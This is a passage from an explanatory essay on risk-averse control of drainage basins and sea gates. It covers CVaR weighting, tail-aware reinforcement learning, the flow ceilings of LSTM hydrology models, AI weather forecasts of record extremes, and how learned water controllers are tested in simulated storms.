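0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 0.5%/0.15 ≈ 1.6%

which is enough to lower S to 5. Any λ above about 18% would do the same.

Brazilian companies and consumer groups disagree about the setting. A consultation in early 2026 drew 45 valid responses, of which 29 favoured a lower weight, (15,30), and 11 favoured (15,40), according to slides by CT PMO/PLD (2026). Opponents of the higher weight said it kept electricity costs artificially high and hurt industry. Its supporters cited recent dry years, possible fuel shortages and investors' need for stable rules. Miguel (2025) had already called (15,40) too conservative.

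In June the government's power-sector monitoring committee kept the risk-aversion setting at (15,40) for 2027. It judged this setting closest to the existing level of caution and credited it with reducing the need for emergency measures, according to the energy ministry (MME) notice *CMSE define os parâmetros do nível de aversão ao risco*.

The technical committee used simulations to quantify the disagreement. With river inflows at 80% of the long-term mean and well-filled reservoirs, going from (15,30) to (15,40) raised thermal generation by about 254 megawatts on average and stored energy by 0.3 percentage points. Across all the settings tested, from (15,30) to (15,50), the yearly costs that feed into consumers' bills varied by R$4.6 billion to R$16.8 billion, depending on the scenario. All four scenarios were dry, however, so they reveal little about the cost of caution in a normal year.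 The committee also advised treating the absolute amounts with care.

According to the ministry's notice, (15,40) in the current model is equivalent to (25,35) in an older one that groups reservoirs together. A regulator who imposed the same α and λ on every controller would therefore get different amounts of caution. It would be better to specify the weight together with the model and check the resulting policy on named storms.

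In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma treats the choice of risk attitude as part of what she calls the moral proxy problem. People's attitudes to risk tend to be inconsistent between small and large gambles. Expected utility theory rules out this inconsistency but doesn't specify which attitude to correct, so a designer cannot simply copy human preferences into a machine. In LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma also says that the choice of attitude can depend on whether one looks at each decision separately or at all of them together.

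A city with 200 of these basins would expect, on average, one of them to get a storm of 35 each year. Keeping every basin at 5 would cost 2,000 a year in water to prevent 1,000 in damage, so the city might reasonably decide not to. That average means little to a family living below one of the basins. Relying on the average is also harder to justify for storms than for car accidents, because one storm can fill many basins on the same day. If all 200 flooded together once in 200 years, the average loss would be the same, but the city would have to pay for 200,000 in damage in a single year.

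*Taking risks on behalf of another* is about whether someone choosing for others may use any reasonable attitude to risk or must defer to theirs. Deference is difficult for a public basin because the people who use the water and those who would be flooded may want different things. It therefore seems that a public body that answers to both groups should set the weight. That body should also keep the weight separate from the estimate of damage. Doubling the cost of overflow to 200 a unit would bring S to the same tipping point as doubling the storm's probability, so an outsider could not tell from the policy which the designer had done.

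### Training a policy for the tail

Once someone has chosen the weight, a program still has to learn the policy. The update that trained the Ann Arbor gate controller estimates an average score, so it cannot minimise CVaR without changes. A common alternative is to run the policy N times and adjust it using only the worst αN runs. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, explain that this discards most of the data, including the runs that went well. If the worst runs all have the same score, the method leaves the policy unchanged.

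In the basin, training on the worst 1% of years can even teach the policy the wrong thing. Suppose the program tries values of S up to 15 and simulates 200 years per batch, so that the worst 1% is two years. About 37% of batches contain no storm of 35. In those batches, the worst two years are the ones in which the policy kept the least water, so the update pushes it to keep more.

Larger batches improve the estimates, but slowly. A thousand simulated years contain about five storms of 35, give or take two. For a policy that keeps 15, the estimated average cost would be −10 with a standard error of about 2, while the estimated CVaR would be 485 with a standard error of about 220. The CVaR error is about a hundred times larger because calculating CVaR involves dividing by α = 0.01.

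Researchers have found several ways to learn more from each run. Luo and Delage add a term based on the quantiles of the cost, which a program can learn from every run. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) estimate the CVaR of a finished policy by restarting the simulator at the situations that most affect the tail. On a small test problem, this cut the mean squared error by 76% compared with complete runs using the same number of simulated steps. The method starts with a small pilot sample, which can miss a rare but important outcome, so they also offer a version that spreads later samples more widely.

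Better estimates do not guarantee a policy that is both safe and useful. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms for safe reinforcement learning on three simulated navigation tasks, with a safety-cost budget of 25 per run. The average cost of the worst 10% of runs was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. One algorithm met the budget with a mean cost of 19, but its worst 10% of runs averaged 139. Such cases may be a minority. In *BCPPO* (2026), 18 of 175 trained policies met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail.

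Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within budget using stricter constraints and tail-aware ones. In navigation tasks with many hazards, the policies almost stopped doing the task, and the tail still exceeded the budget. In two tasks with simulated running robots, several methods brought the tail within budget while the robots kept running well. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that controlling the tail depends on whether the policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful.

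In drainage, this limit can be physical. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) simulated two stormwater tanks joined by an automated valve. Optimising for the tail barely improved the worst 1% of outcomes, because gravity limited how much water the valve could move. The calculations can also be slow. In *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (2021), finding CVaR policies for two tanks and a pump took 136 hours on 30 processor cores.

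A controller could in principle keep learning about the tail while it operates. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only one continuous run and no knowledge of the probabilities. But the method minimises the tail cost of a system in a steady state, and a system in a warming climate does not settle into one.

Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate tail costs from less extreme ones. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, take the losses above a high threshold and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, under which the chance that a loss exceeds the threshold by more than y is

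(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

with scale σ and shape ξ. They calculate CVaR from the fitted curve and train a neural network to reduce it. An earlier version, in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024), worked only for policies with few parameters.

They tested the method on a simulated financial problem, hedging an option against rare jumps in price. In 100,000 ordinary simulations, the new policy and one trained on the raw CVaR had the same average loss. In 3,000 simulations of the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes, the new policy reduced the average loss from 17.49 to 10.03. The advantage held with 50,000 to 400,000 training runs, which suggests that fitting the tail can help even when simulations are plentiful.

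The method works only if the recorded losses contain some information about the tail. A policy that keeps 15 units in the basin has the same loss in all forty recorded years, so there is no tail to fit and no sign in the data of the first overflow. An engineer could instead fit the curve to storm volumes and calculate the overflow from those, but with only forty storms, the shape of that curve is uncertain too.

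## Can a learned model be right about events beyond its record?

A controller that gives rare storms the right weight can still open the gate too late, because it often acts on a prediction of how much water is coming, and that prediction may be wrong. If the prediction comes from a learned model, the controller's performance in a record storm depends on how the model extrapolates. Researchers have studied this most closely for river flow and weather, and their findings seem at first to contradict one another.

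### Why a common river model has a ceiling

Many hydrologists now predict river flow with a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. The network processes a year of daily weather one day at a time and carries forward a set of numbers called cell states, which can track things like snow and soil moisture. Each day it updates every cell state c and calculates a hidden state h from it:

c_t = f · c_{t−1} + i · g

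h_t = o · tanh(c_t)

Here g is the new information from the day's weather, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o are numbers between 0 and 1, which the network recalculates every day. They determine how much of the old cell state to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the result to pass on. A linear layer then converts the n hidden states into a predicted flow:

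y = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Training fixes the bias b and the weights w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, and o is never more than 1, so every hidden state also lies between −1 and 1. No term in the sum can exceed the absolute value of its weight, which gives

y ≤ b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the weather, so no amount of rain can raise the prediction above it. A toy network with a bias of 5 and weights of 30, −20 and 15 has a ceiling of 5 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 70. Its prediction gets close to 70 only if the three hidden states approach 1, −1 and 1 on the same day. With hidden states of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.8, the prediction is 54, so the highest flow a network predicts in practice can be well below its ceiling.

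Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, credit this derivation to Kratzert, Gauch and Klotz (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*. Baste and colleagues calculated the ceiling for five networks trained on ten years of daily data from 196 Swiss catchments. Hydrologists express flow as a depth of water over the whole catchment so that they can compare it with rainfall. The ceiling averaged 73 mm a day, but the largest flow in the training data was 183 mm a day, during a flood in August 2005. For a catchment of 100 square kilometres, these flows equal 84 and 212 cubic metres per second.

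The networks had trained on that flood 20 times, once in each pass through the data, and still could not reproduce it. Their average scores were high despite this failure, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (hydrologists' version of R²) of 0.84. Only 66 days in the training data, about 0.01%, had flows above the ceiling, so errors on those days hardly affected the scores. Baste and colleagues suggest that fitting these few floods might have made ordinary predictions worse, and that squared-error training tends to underestimate rare outliers, but their experiments could not separate these causes.

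### Design storms in Switzerland

Baste and colleagues tested how the LSTMs respond to heavier rain, using 201 very wet days in 25 of the catchments. They replaced the measured rain with design rainfall for return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years, which the Swiss weather service estimates from station records. The LSTMs predicted a flow of at most 60 mm a day, after 304 mm of rain in one day. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days did not produce a higher prediction.

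In the three one-day cases with the most runoff, the 300-year storm had 39% more rain than the 50-year storm, but the predicted flow was only 6% higher. A controller using this forecast would prepare for almost the same inflow in both storms. Hydrologists usually expect the share of rain that runs off in real catchments to grow as the ground becomes saturated, but the share predicted by the networks shrank.

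The flattening of tanh explains only part of this. In the one-day storms, about 41% to 75% of the cell states had reached the flat part of the curve, and this share barely changed when the rain increased to 1,000 mm. The gates limited the response earlier. In most one-day storms, either the input gate kept the new rain out of the cell states or the forget gate discarded most of what they already held.

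Baste and colleagues compared the LSTMs with a hybrid model, in which a network sets the parameters of a conventional model of connected water stores. The stores conserve water, so rain that enters them must eventually evaporate or flow out. In the same three cases, the hybrid's predicted flow increased by 51%. They also tried larger networks and more data:

| Model | Ceiling (mm a day) | Highest flow in the design storms | Largest flow in training |
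|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 hidden states, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 hidden states, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 hidden states, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |
| Hybrid model, Swiss data | none | 144 | 183 |

Larger networks and more data raised the maximum flow the networks could predict more than they raised the actual predictions. Giving the largest errors extra weight in training raised the small networks' maximum to about 101 mm, but the flows they predicted for the design storms did not rise as much, and they became less accurate overall. Replacing the outer tanh with a function that has no upper limit made training unstable.

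No river flows were measured for these artificial storms, so the experiment can show that a response is implausible but not how large the error is. The hybrid may also be wrong, because its nearly linear response follows from its design, whereas real runoff might rise faster than the rain. Baste and colleagues left temperature and sunshine unchanged on the altered days, and used rainfall from single stations in models trained on catchment averages, which are usually lower in a severe storm. The LSTMs and the hybrid differed much less for storms lasting three or five days. In catchments with little runoff, the LSTMs often predicted more flow than the hybrid.

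### Floods withheld from training

Another way to test extrapolation is to withhold real floods from training and see how well the model predicts them. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues did this for 498 American catchments in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022). They trained an LSTM only on years in which the highest flow had a return period of five years or less, and tested it on years with larger floods. The LSTM's median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency in the test years was 0.81, compared with 0.66 for a conventional model calibrated on the same mild years and 0.67 for the US National Water Model, which represents the physical processes in more detail.

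The LSTM had the smallest average error in the height of flood peaks, except for return periods of 25 to 100 years, where the National Water Model did slightly better. The National Water Model had an advantage because its calibration had not excluded extreme years. Frame and colleagues concluded that hydrologists were wrong to expect data-driven models to become unreliable in extreme events. To their surprise, an LSTM constrained to conserve water predicted the unfamiliar floods less well than the ordinary LSTM.

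Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues repeated the test on 531 American catchments with a hybrid like the one in the Swiss study (*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, 2025). The LSTM was slightly better for floods with return periods of up to 25 years. For larger floods, the LSTM and the hybrid differed less than training runs of the same model from different random starting points. For floods beyond the 100-year level, all the models had errors close to 60%, which is too large for operating a gate.

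The LSTM had a ceiling here too, at 83.9 mm a day, and its highest prediction was 78.9 mm. In a group of rainy catchments in the Pacific Northwest, the hybrid predicted the most extreme floods better than the LSTM did. Of the ten catchments there with the largest errors, seven had floods above the LSTM's ceiling. The hybrid also underestimated many extreme floods, partly because its water stores release water too slowly in a cloudburst. In some cases the recorded rainfall was probably too low, and a model that conserves water cannot correct for rain that the gauges missed.

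These results are compatible with the Swiss ones. Frame and colleagues withheld floods that were extreme for their own catchment, but they trained a single network on all the catchments together. A 100-year flood in a dry catchment may be an ordinary flow in a wet one, so the network had trained on many flows of that size. Kratzert and colleagues' advice to train on many catchments helps for the same reason. The ceiling matters only for the few catchments whose floods are large by the standards of the whole data set. The LSTM can therefore be the best available model for most catchments and still fail badly on those with the largest floods per square kilometre.

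The studies used daily data, and the American catchments have largely natural flows. An urban basin that fills within an hour could behave quite differently.

### Records in the weather

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 peer-reviewed studies. It finds that AI models usually do better than physics-based ones on temperature extremes and the tracks of tropical cyclones, but tend to do worse on the intensity of events. Only a handful of the studies examined record-breaking weather, and physics-based models did better in most of those.

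In the largest of these studies, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified places where the weather in 2018 and 2020 broke the local record from the AI models' training period. In 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, counting each grid point separately. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models did better over all days, but HRES did better on the records at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models underestimated both the number and the intensity of records, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the models' limited ability to extrapolate.

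The AI models in this test were deterministic, so each gave one forecast instead of a range. Developers often train such models to minimise either squared or absolute error. Expected squared error is smallest when a model forecasts the average of all the weather that could follow from the present state, and expected absolute error is smallest when it forecasts the median. Both are less extreme than the worst of the possible outcomes.

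### Why a perfect forecast falls short on record days

Suppose tomorrow's temperature, measured as a departure from normal, has a predictable part M and an unpredictable part ε:

X = M + ε

The two parts are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best possible single forecast is M, which is both the average and the median of what could happen. Now select only the days on which the temperature turned out to be 4. Both parts were probably high on those days, and because their variances are equal, each accounts for half of the total on average:

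average of M when X = 4: 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2

The perfect forecast is therefore 2 too low on these days. On days when the temperature was 6, it is 3 too low, so its error grows with the margin, as it does in the AI models. The forecast still has no bias, because the temperature averages 2 over all the days when it predicts 2. Values above 4 also occur about 70 times as often as it predicts them, since M varies less than X. Adding 2 to every forecast would greatly reduce the errors on the selected days but make the forecasts wrong on all the others.

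Van Velthoven and colleagues derive this effect in a general form and conclude that larger errors on larger records do not by themselves show that a model cannot extrapolate. But the effect doesn't explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single simulated outcome, which one can represent as M plus independent noise of its own. On days when the temperature is 4, such a forecast also averages 2, but its mean squared error is 5.5, compared with 4.5 for M. A perfect average should therefore have a smaller error than a single simulation even on record days.

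Part of the explanation is which dataset researchers treat as the true weather. They often use ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which is also the training data for most AI models. Others use the analysis that HRES starts from, which comes from the same physics-based system as HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, with two-day forecasts. On days with heat records in ERA5, the typical error against ERA5 was 2.27 °C for HRES and 1.42 °C for GraphCast. Measured against the HRES analysis, the same forecasts for the same days had errors of 0.87 °C for HRES and 1.40 °C for GraphCast, which reversed the ranking.

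For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever reference Zhang and colleagues used. The choice of reference may not fully explain the heat results either, because HRES still did better than versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to the HRES analysis. The deterministic models probably have some real weakness on records, though a smaller one than the first comparison suggested.

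### Ensembles that forecast a range

Newer AI systems produce an ensemble of possible outcomes, so researchers can test whether they gave a record a reasonable probability. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two of these systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used forecasts up to five days ahead for all land in 2022. A record was a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

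The main measure of whether a forecast gave records the right probability was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for no record). For three-day forecasts of heat records, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. Forecasting centres usually correct such an ensemble statistically before using it, and a simple correction of this kind lowered the ensemble's score by 14%.

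Wessel and colleagues also counted the records that were hotter than every member of the ensemble:

| Ensemble | Records above every member | Observed records for each one forecast, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The share above every member is easy to misread because it also depends on selecting days by their outcome. In the example with M and ε, even a perfect ensemble of 50 members would lie entirely below about 39% of the temperatures of 4. A forecaster can also lower the share by predicting too much heat everywhere, which the last column would show. The corrected physics-based ensemble and the AI ensembles all missed few records, but the physics-based ensemble forecast too many, while the AI ensembles forecast nearly the right number.

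The choice of reference dataset also affects these results. In 2022, the HRES analysis had 795,818 heat records and ERA5 had 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the two AI ensembles no longer had a consistent advantage. Wessel and colleagues therefore turned to 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI system had trained on directly. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10 to 19%, and WeatherGen by 7 to 16%. But 50 to 52% of the station records exceeded the forecasts of every AI member, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. An operator who depends on conditions at one place should expect miss rates closer to these station figures than to those in the table.

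Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles in 2022 to see whether the advantage lasts further beyond the record. They scored the forecast probability and size of records on all days, including days without one. For two-day heat forecasts, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the physics-based one at the old record, and 55 to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. The standard deviation is that of the local maximum for that month from year to year.

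That result is weak evidence of good extrapolation, because the data contained only 28 cases of heat so far beyond the record, some of them probably from the same heatwave. Measured against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often, and much of the AI ensembles' gain came from raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. The result for cold is more convincing, because there were 203 cases at the same distance beyond the record, and the AI ensembles kept an advantage of 20 to 42% and reduced the error on the records that occurred.

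In wind forecasts two days ahead, three of the four AI ensembles were 16 to 19% better than the physics-based one at the level of the old record, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, for winds two standard deviations beyond the record, only one of the four was still better. For tropical cyclones, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the AI ensemble FGN forecast location better than ECMWF's ensemble for 90% of the storms they evaluated in 2025, but that AI ensembles still have limitations in forecasting intensity.

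Messori and colleagues considered only peer-reviewed studies, so they left out both October 2026 studies of heat records. For heat, the newer studies are the better guide because they test the kind of system that forecasters are starting to use and count false alarms as well as misses. But each covers only one year, and neither tests forecasts of rain.

### New to one place or new to the world?

In July 2022 the United Kingdom reached 40 °C for the first time. A day and a half before the peak in London, every member of the physics-based ensemble was too cool, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed peak. But a global model's training data included many days of 40 °C in other countries, so predicting a local record is a weaker test of extrapolation than it appears. Predicting a withheld flood in a dry catchment is a weaker test for the same reason.

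To test extrapolation properly, researchers have to remove a kind of event from the whole training set. Messori and colleagues describe an early example from 2019. A neural network learned a simple system of chaotic equations almost perfectly, but performed very poorly in any region of the system left out of training. Sun and colleagues (2025) trained the AI weather model FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones, and it then did poorly at predicting Category 5 storms, the strongest class.

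By contrast, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model AIFS forecast the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 up to eight days ahead, even though the rainfall was about twice the largest amount in the training data for the region. Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data, and call this transfer from one region to another "translocation". Together, the two results suggest that AI models can forecast a familiar kind of storm in a new place but have trouble forecasting one stronger than any they have trained on.

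If that is right, the risk depends on where the controller operates. A city in a mild climate may soon have weather that other cities have had for decades, and a global model has probably learned from it. For the hottest and wettest places, no other place provides such examples, and as the climate warms, their new records will increasingly exceed anything in the training set. Developers could add simulations of a warmer climate to the training data, but Messori and colleagues say that this is still largely untested.

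Heavy rain is harder to judge than heat. During the 2021 flood in Henan, China, which broke the national record for hourly rain, GraphCast located the rain better than HRES but underestimated the total, even in forecasts that started when the event did. For a drainage basin, the total matters most. Combining learned and physics-based models may help. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, driving a regional physics-based model with Pangu-Weather's forecast of the surrounding weather extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 to 8.5 days ahead.

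### Using such forecasts to control a gate

An engineer can calculate an upper limit on an LSTM's flow predictions from its weights before installing it. If that limit is 73 mm a day, a fallback set to take over when predicted flow exceeds 80 will never do so. Because the model's highest prediction can be well below the calculated limit, the engineer should also run it with steadily heavier rain to find the flow at which its predictions level off. The fallback's trigger has to be below that flow or use a measured water level instead.

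The controller should also receive the whole range of outcomes in a weather forecast, not only the average. In the invented basin that keeps 15 units of water, draining is the better choice when the chance of the damaging storm exceeds 1.5%. Suppose that storm corresponds to a value above 4 in the example with M and ε, and that today's average forecast is 2. The chance of exceeding 4 is then 2.3%, so the controller should drain the basin. A controller that only compares the average with 4 will keep the water.

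Counting ensemble members would not be reliable enough either. If the true chance of exceeding 4 is 2.3%, a perfect ensemble of 50 has no member above 4 about a third of the time, and a rule that acts on the share of members above 4 would then do nothing. A larger ensemble, or a curve fitted to the members, estimates such a small probability better, though the curve again requires an assumption about the tail.

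The best forecast also depends on how the controller uses it. Messori and colleagues cite a comparison of HRES and AIFS for extreme temperature and wind. HRES missed fewer events, so it was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the loss, while AIFS was more valuable where protection is expensive because it raised fewer false alarms. Draining the invented basin is cheap compared with the damage it can prevent, so its operator should prefer the forecast with fewer misses, even if its average score is worse.

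The evidence now supports using an AI ensemble for systems whose main danger is heat, such as data-centre cooling, preferably after checking the ensemble against a local weather station. A drainage gate needs both a rain forecast and a model that converts the rain into flow. A perfect forecast of a 300-year storm is of little use if the flow model responds as it would to a 50-year storm. A hybrid flow model is safer for a catchment whose floods could approach the ceiling, even though an LSTM may be more accurate on most days.

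## How learned water controllers perform in unfamiliar storms

A controller with a good inflow forecast can still open the gate too late or too far. Controllers are also harder to test than forecasts. Researchers can compare an old forecast with what happened, but they have no record of how full a basin would have been under a different policy. They therefore use a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions change the conditions it faces next.

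That system is nearly always a simulation. Rimer, Mullapudi and colleagues (2021) explain that testing strategies on a real drainage network is often infeasible, because mistakes are dangerous and storms vary so much. Their software, *pystorms*, provides seven simulated networks for comparing controllers. Researchers had usually tested each algorithm on a single network and compared it only with the same network uncontrolled, which makes most algorithms look very effective. *Enhancement of urban drainage system resilience*, a review of AI in drainage, finds that most of the work is at an early stage and is not yet widely used in practice. All the learned controllers discussed below ran only in simulation.

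### One training storm, seventy test storms

The Ann Arbor gate controller, which trained on one 25-year storm, did badly with its simplest scoring rule. After 5,000 simulated storms, its score had not settled, and the gate opened and shut in rapid bursts. A more detailed rule, with penalties that grew with the water level and the outflow, produced a stable policy. In the training storm, this policy kept the gate 54% open throughout. A fixed outlet of the same size would have done equally well, so the result is no evidence that the policy responds sensibly when conditions change.

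Mullapudi and colleagues also trained a policy to control three basins at once. At each step it could open or close each gate by 5%, or leave it alone, which gives 27 combinations. A first attempt used about 52 days of computing without reaching a stable score. A modified neural network scored higher, but its score still did not stabilize, so the team kept the best run. In the training storm, that policy left two gates at least 95% open and effectively controlled only the basin furthest upstream.

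They then tested the policy on 70 artificial storms with return periods of 1 to 100 years, lasting from five minutes to 24 hours. Some were more severe than the training storm, which makes the test unusual in this field. The policy did about as well as no control in small, short storms, but better in storms with return periods of at least 10 years that lasted more than two hours. Its performance did not collapse in the largest storms. That is encouraging, but the policy leaves two of its three gates almost fully open, so it has few ways to go wrong in a larger storm.

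A simple baseline rule, designed to keep all the basins equally full relative to their size, did better than the learned policy. It held the outflow below the limit without flooding. Mullapudi and colleagues accept that this rule could well be preferable for their network, but expect such rules to be hard to tune by hand in larger systems with several aims.

The largest test storm was also only moderately larger than the training storm. In the imaginary city with Gumbel rainfall, the 25-year storm is 180 mm and the 100-year storm is 215 mm, a difference of about 20%. Some real rainfall events have exceeded the previous record by 20 to 50%. All 70 storms also followed the same standard pattern over time, so the test could not show whether a policy fails when rain comes in an unusual sequence of bursts. Mullapudi and colleagues ran one pair of back-to-back storms, but these were only 5-year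 and 2-year storms.

They had already fitted the real Ann Arbor network with wireless sensors and valves, and planned to use it for field tests later.

### Why a random split misses record storms

*Mitigation of Flooding in Stormwater Systems Utilizing Imperfect Forecasting and Sensor Data* (2020) used measured storms from Norfolk, a coastal city in Virginia. From ten years of observations, the researchers selected 100 rainfall episodes that flooded the simulated drainage system when nothing adjusted its outlets. They trained controllers on 85 episodes chosen at random and tested them on the other 15. The controllers reduced flood volume by 70.5% on average compared with leaving the outlets unadjusted.

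One controller had perfect data, another had imperfect rainfall forecasts, and a third had imperfect rainfall forecasts and imperfect water-level data. Their results differed by no more than 5%. This is good evidence that the method tolerates noisy inputs, but the noise was added to familiar storms, so the result is not evidence of how the method performs in unfamiliar ones.

With a random split, the largest of the 100 storms has a 15% chance of landing in the test set. There is therefore an 85% chance that no test storm is larger than the largest training storm. The expected number of test storms beyond the training range is

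15 / (85 + 1) ≈ 0.17

The test set has a 44% chance of containing none of the five largest storms. Storms from the same wet week may also be divided between the training and test sets, so that a test episode closely resembles a training episode.

Researchers can instead split the storms by severity, training on the 85 smallest and testing on the 15 largest, so that every test storm is larger than any in training. Frame and colleagues did something similar when they left large floods out of a river-flow model's training data. In the imaginary city, an engineer could train on the years in which the largest storm was below the 5-year size of 137.5 mm. That leaves about eight of forty years for testing, and the largest storm in those years would typically be around 200 mm, nearly 50% above the training limit.

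A severity split, which reserves the most severe storms for testing, makes the test harsher than real use, because the designer would normally train the final policy on every available storm. The researcher must also choose a measure of severity. The storm with the most rain may not have the most intense hour, and a third storm may cause the most flooding, so it would make sense to repeat the split for each measure. Splitting by date, with the oldest storms for training, imitates how a city would use the policy. But in a stationary climate, the last 15 of 100 storms are no more likely to contain the largest one than 15 chosen at random.

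Averaging results across storms can also hide a failure. If a controller achieves a 75.5% reduction in each of fourteen storms but only 0.5% in a fifteenth, the largest, its average reduction is still 70.5%. Listing the result for each test storm in order of size would reveal the failure.

### Stronger baselines and newer drainage controllers

*Flood mitigation in coastal urban catchments using real-time stormwater infrastructure control* compared a learned controller with stronger alternatives, in a simulation of two hypothetical retention ponds draining towards a tidal shore. Reinforcement learning reduced flooding by 32% compared with the passive system, and by an additional 19% compared with rule-based control. Model predictive control was 3% better than the learned policy but took 88 times as long to run, so on this evidence the learned policy's main advantage over the best alternative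 is speed. In a related Norfolk study, a learned policy that also had to keep the ponds at target water levels reduced flooding by only 4% compared with the passive system. The large difference between 4% and 70.5% suggests that such figures depend heavily on the network and the controller's other goals.

Huang, Wang and Dong (2025), in *Dimensions of superiority*, compared reinforcement learning with conventional real-time control on a drainage system in Suzhou, China. Across 31 historical rainfall events, several cooperating learned controllers reduced the risk of flooding and overflow by 15.1% to 43.5% on average. Huang and colleagues also found reinforcement learning better on decision time, robustness and adaptability. This comparison is more useful than one with a passive system because many cities already have some control. But a controller can be robust to faulty sensors, or adapt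 to a changed network, and still fail in a storm larger than any in its training. The averages over the 31 events do not show whether that would happen in Suzhou.

The November 2026 system from Tian and colleagues, which reads official rainfall warnings, was not trained on storms. General-purpose language models choose the pump settings, using written instructions about the network and how operators have run it. The system therefore has no training range in the usual sense for the ten test events to exceed, but its performance can still be compared across events of increasing severity.

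In the two events that were worst under the existing pump rules, the language-model system reduced flooding and overflow by 69% and 74%, compared with 77% over all ten events. It also fell furthest behind model predictive control in these two events, which accounted for 52,200 of the 92,000 cubic metres of extra flooding and overflow it allowed across the ten. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since the predictive controller had perfect rainfall forecasts. Still, these results give no reason to expect the average reduction to hold in a much larger storm. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, so it does not show which of the two kinds of AI controller performs better.

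The rainfall in the tests may also have been too smooth. Tian and colleagues took it from a reconstruction of past weather with grid cells about 25 km wide, which spreads a local cloudburst over a large area. One sample event in their supplement had 69.1 mm of rain in three days, with no more than 7.2 mm in any hour. China's highest rainstorm warning, red, means at least 100 mm in three hours.

That warning scale could cause trouble in a record storm, because the system converts a warning's grade into an amount of rain and no grade is higher than red. Unless the warning's text also gives an amount, a storm of 250 mm in three hours would look the same to the system as one of 100 mm. The system also reads water levels and rain gauges, but these would show the difference only once the rain was falling.

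Tian and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in performance among the four language models they tried, but replacing words in the instructions with synonyms changed the results. The standard deviation across rewordings was 4.8% of the mean for the most consistent model and larger for the others. Forecasters may describe an unprecedented storm in unusual language, so it would be worth testing the system on warnings written for hypothetical storms.

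### Sea gates that relearn with the forecast

The plan for the Danish sea-gate controller is to retrain it on each new forecast. If a forecast includes a record-high sea level, the controller will have trained on that level before it occurs.

Ringkøbing Fjord covers 290 square kilometres. The simulation assumes that its surface is flat and calculates the flow through the gates as

Q = K · A · √|Δh|

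where A is the open area below the waterline, Δh is the difference in level between the sea and the fjord, and K is a constant, about 3.8 for water flowing in and 3.5 for water flowing out. Water can leave only while the sea is lower than the fjord, so a rising sea shortens the periods in which operators can drain it.

Every ten minutes the policy chooses to open no gates, one gate or all 14. Three requirements concern safety. The fjord must stay between 0 and 25 cm above a reference level. Large inflows from the sea are allowed only when the wind is at least 8 metres per second, because the wind mixes the salt water into the fjord. The gates must stay shut when the fjord and sea levels differ by more than a metre, because the force of the water could damage them. The policy should also let fish through, keep boats from waiting and avoid wearing out the gates. The scoring rule gives time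 outside the safe range a weight of one million, compared with 20 for each change of the gates. Kristjansen and colleagues call the choice of weights a political matter.

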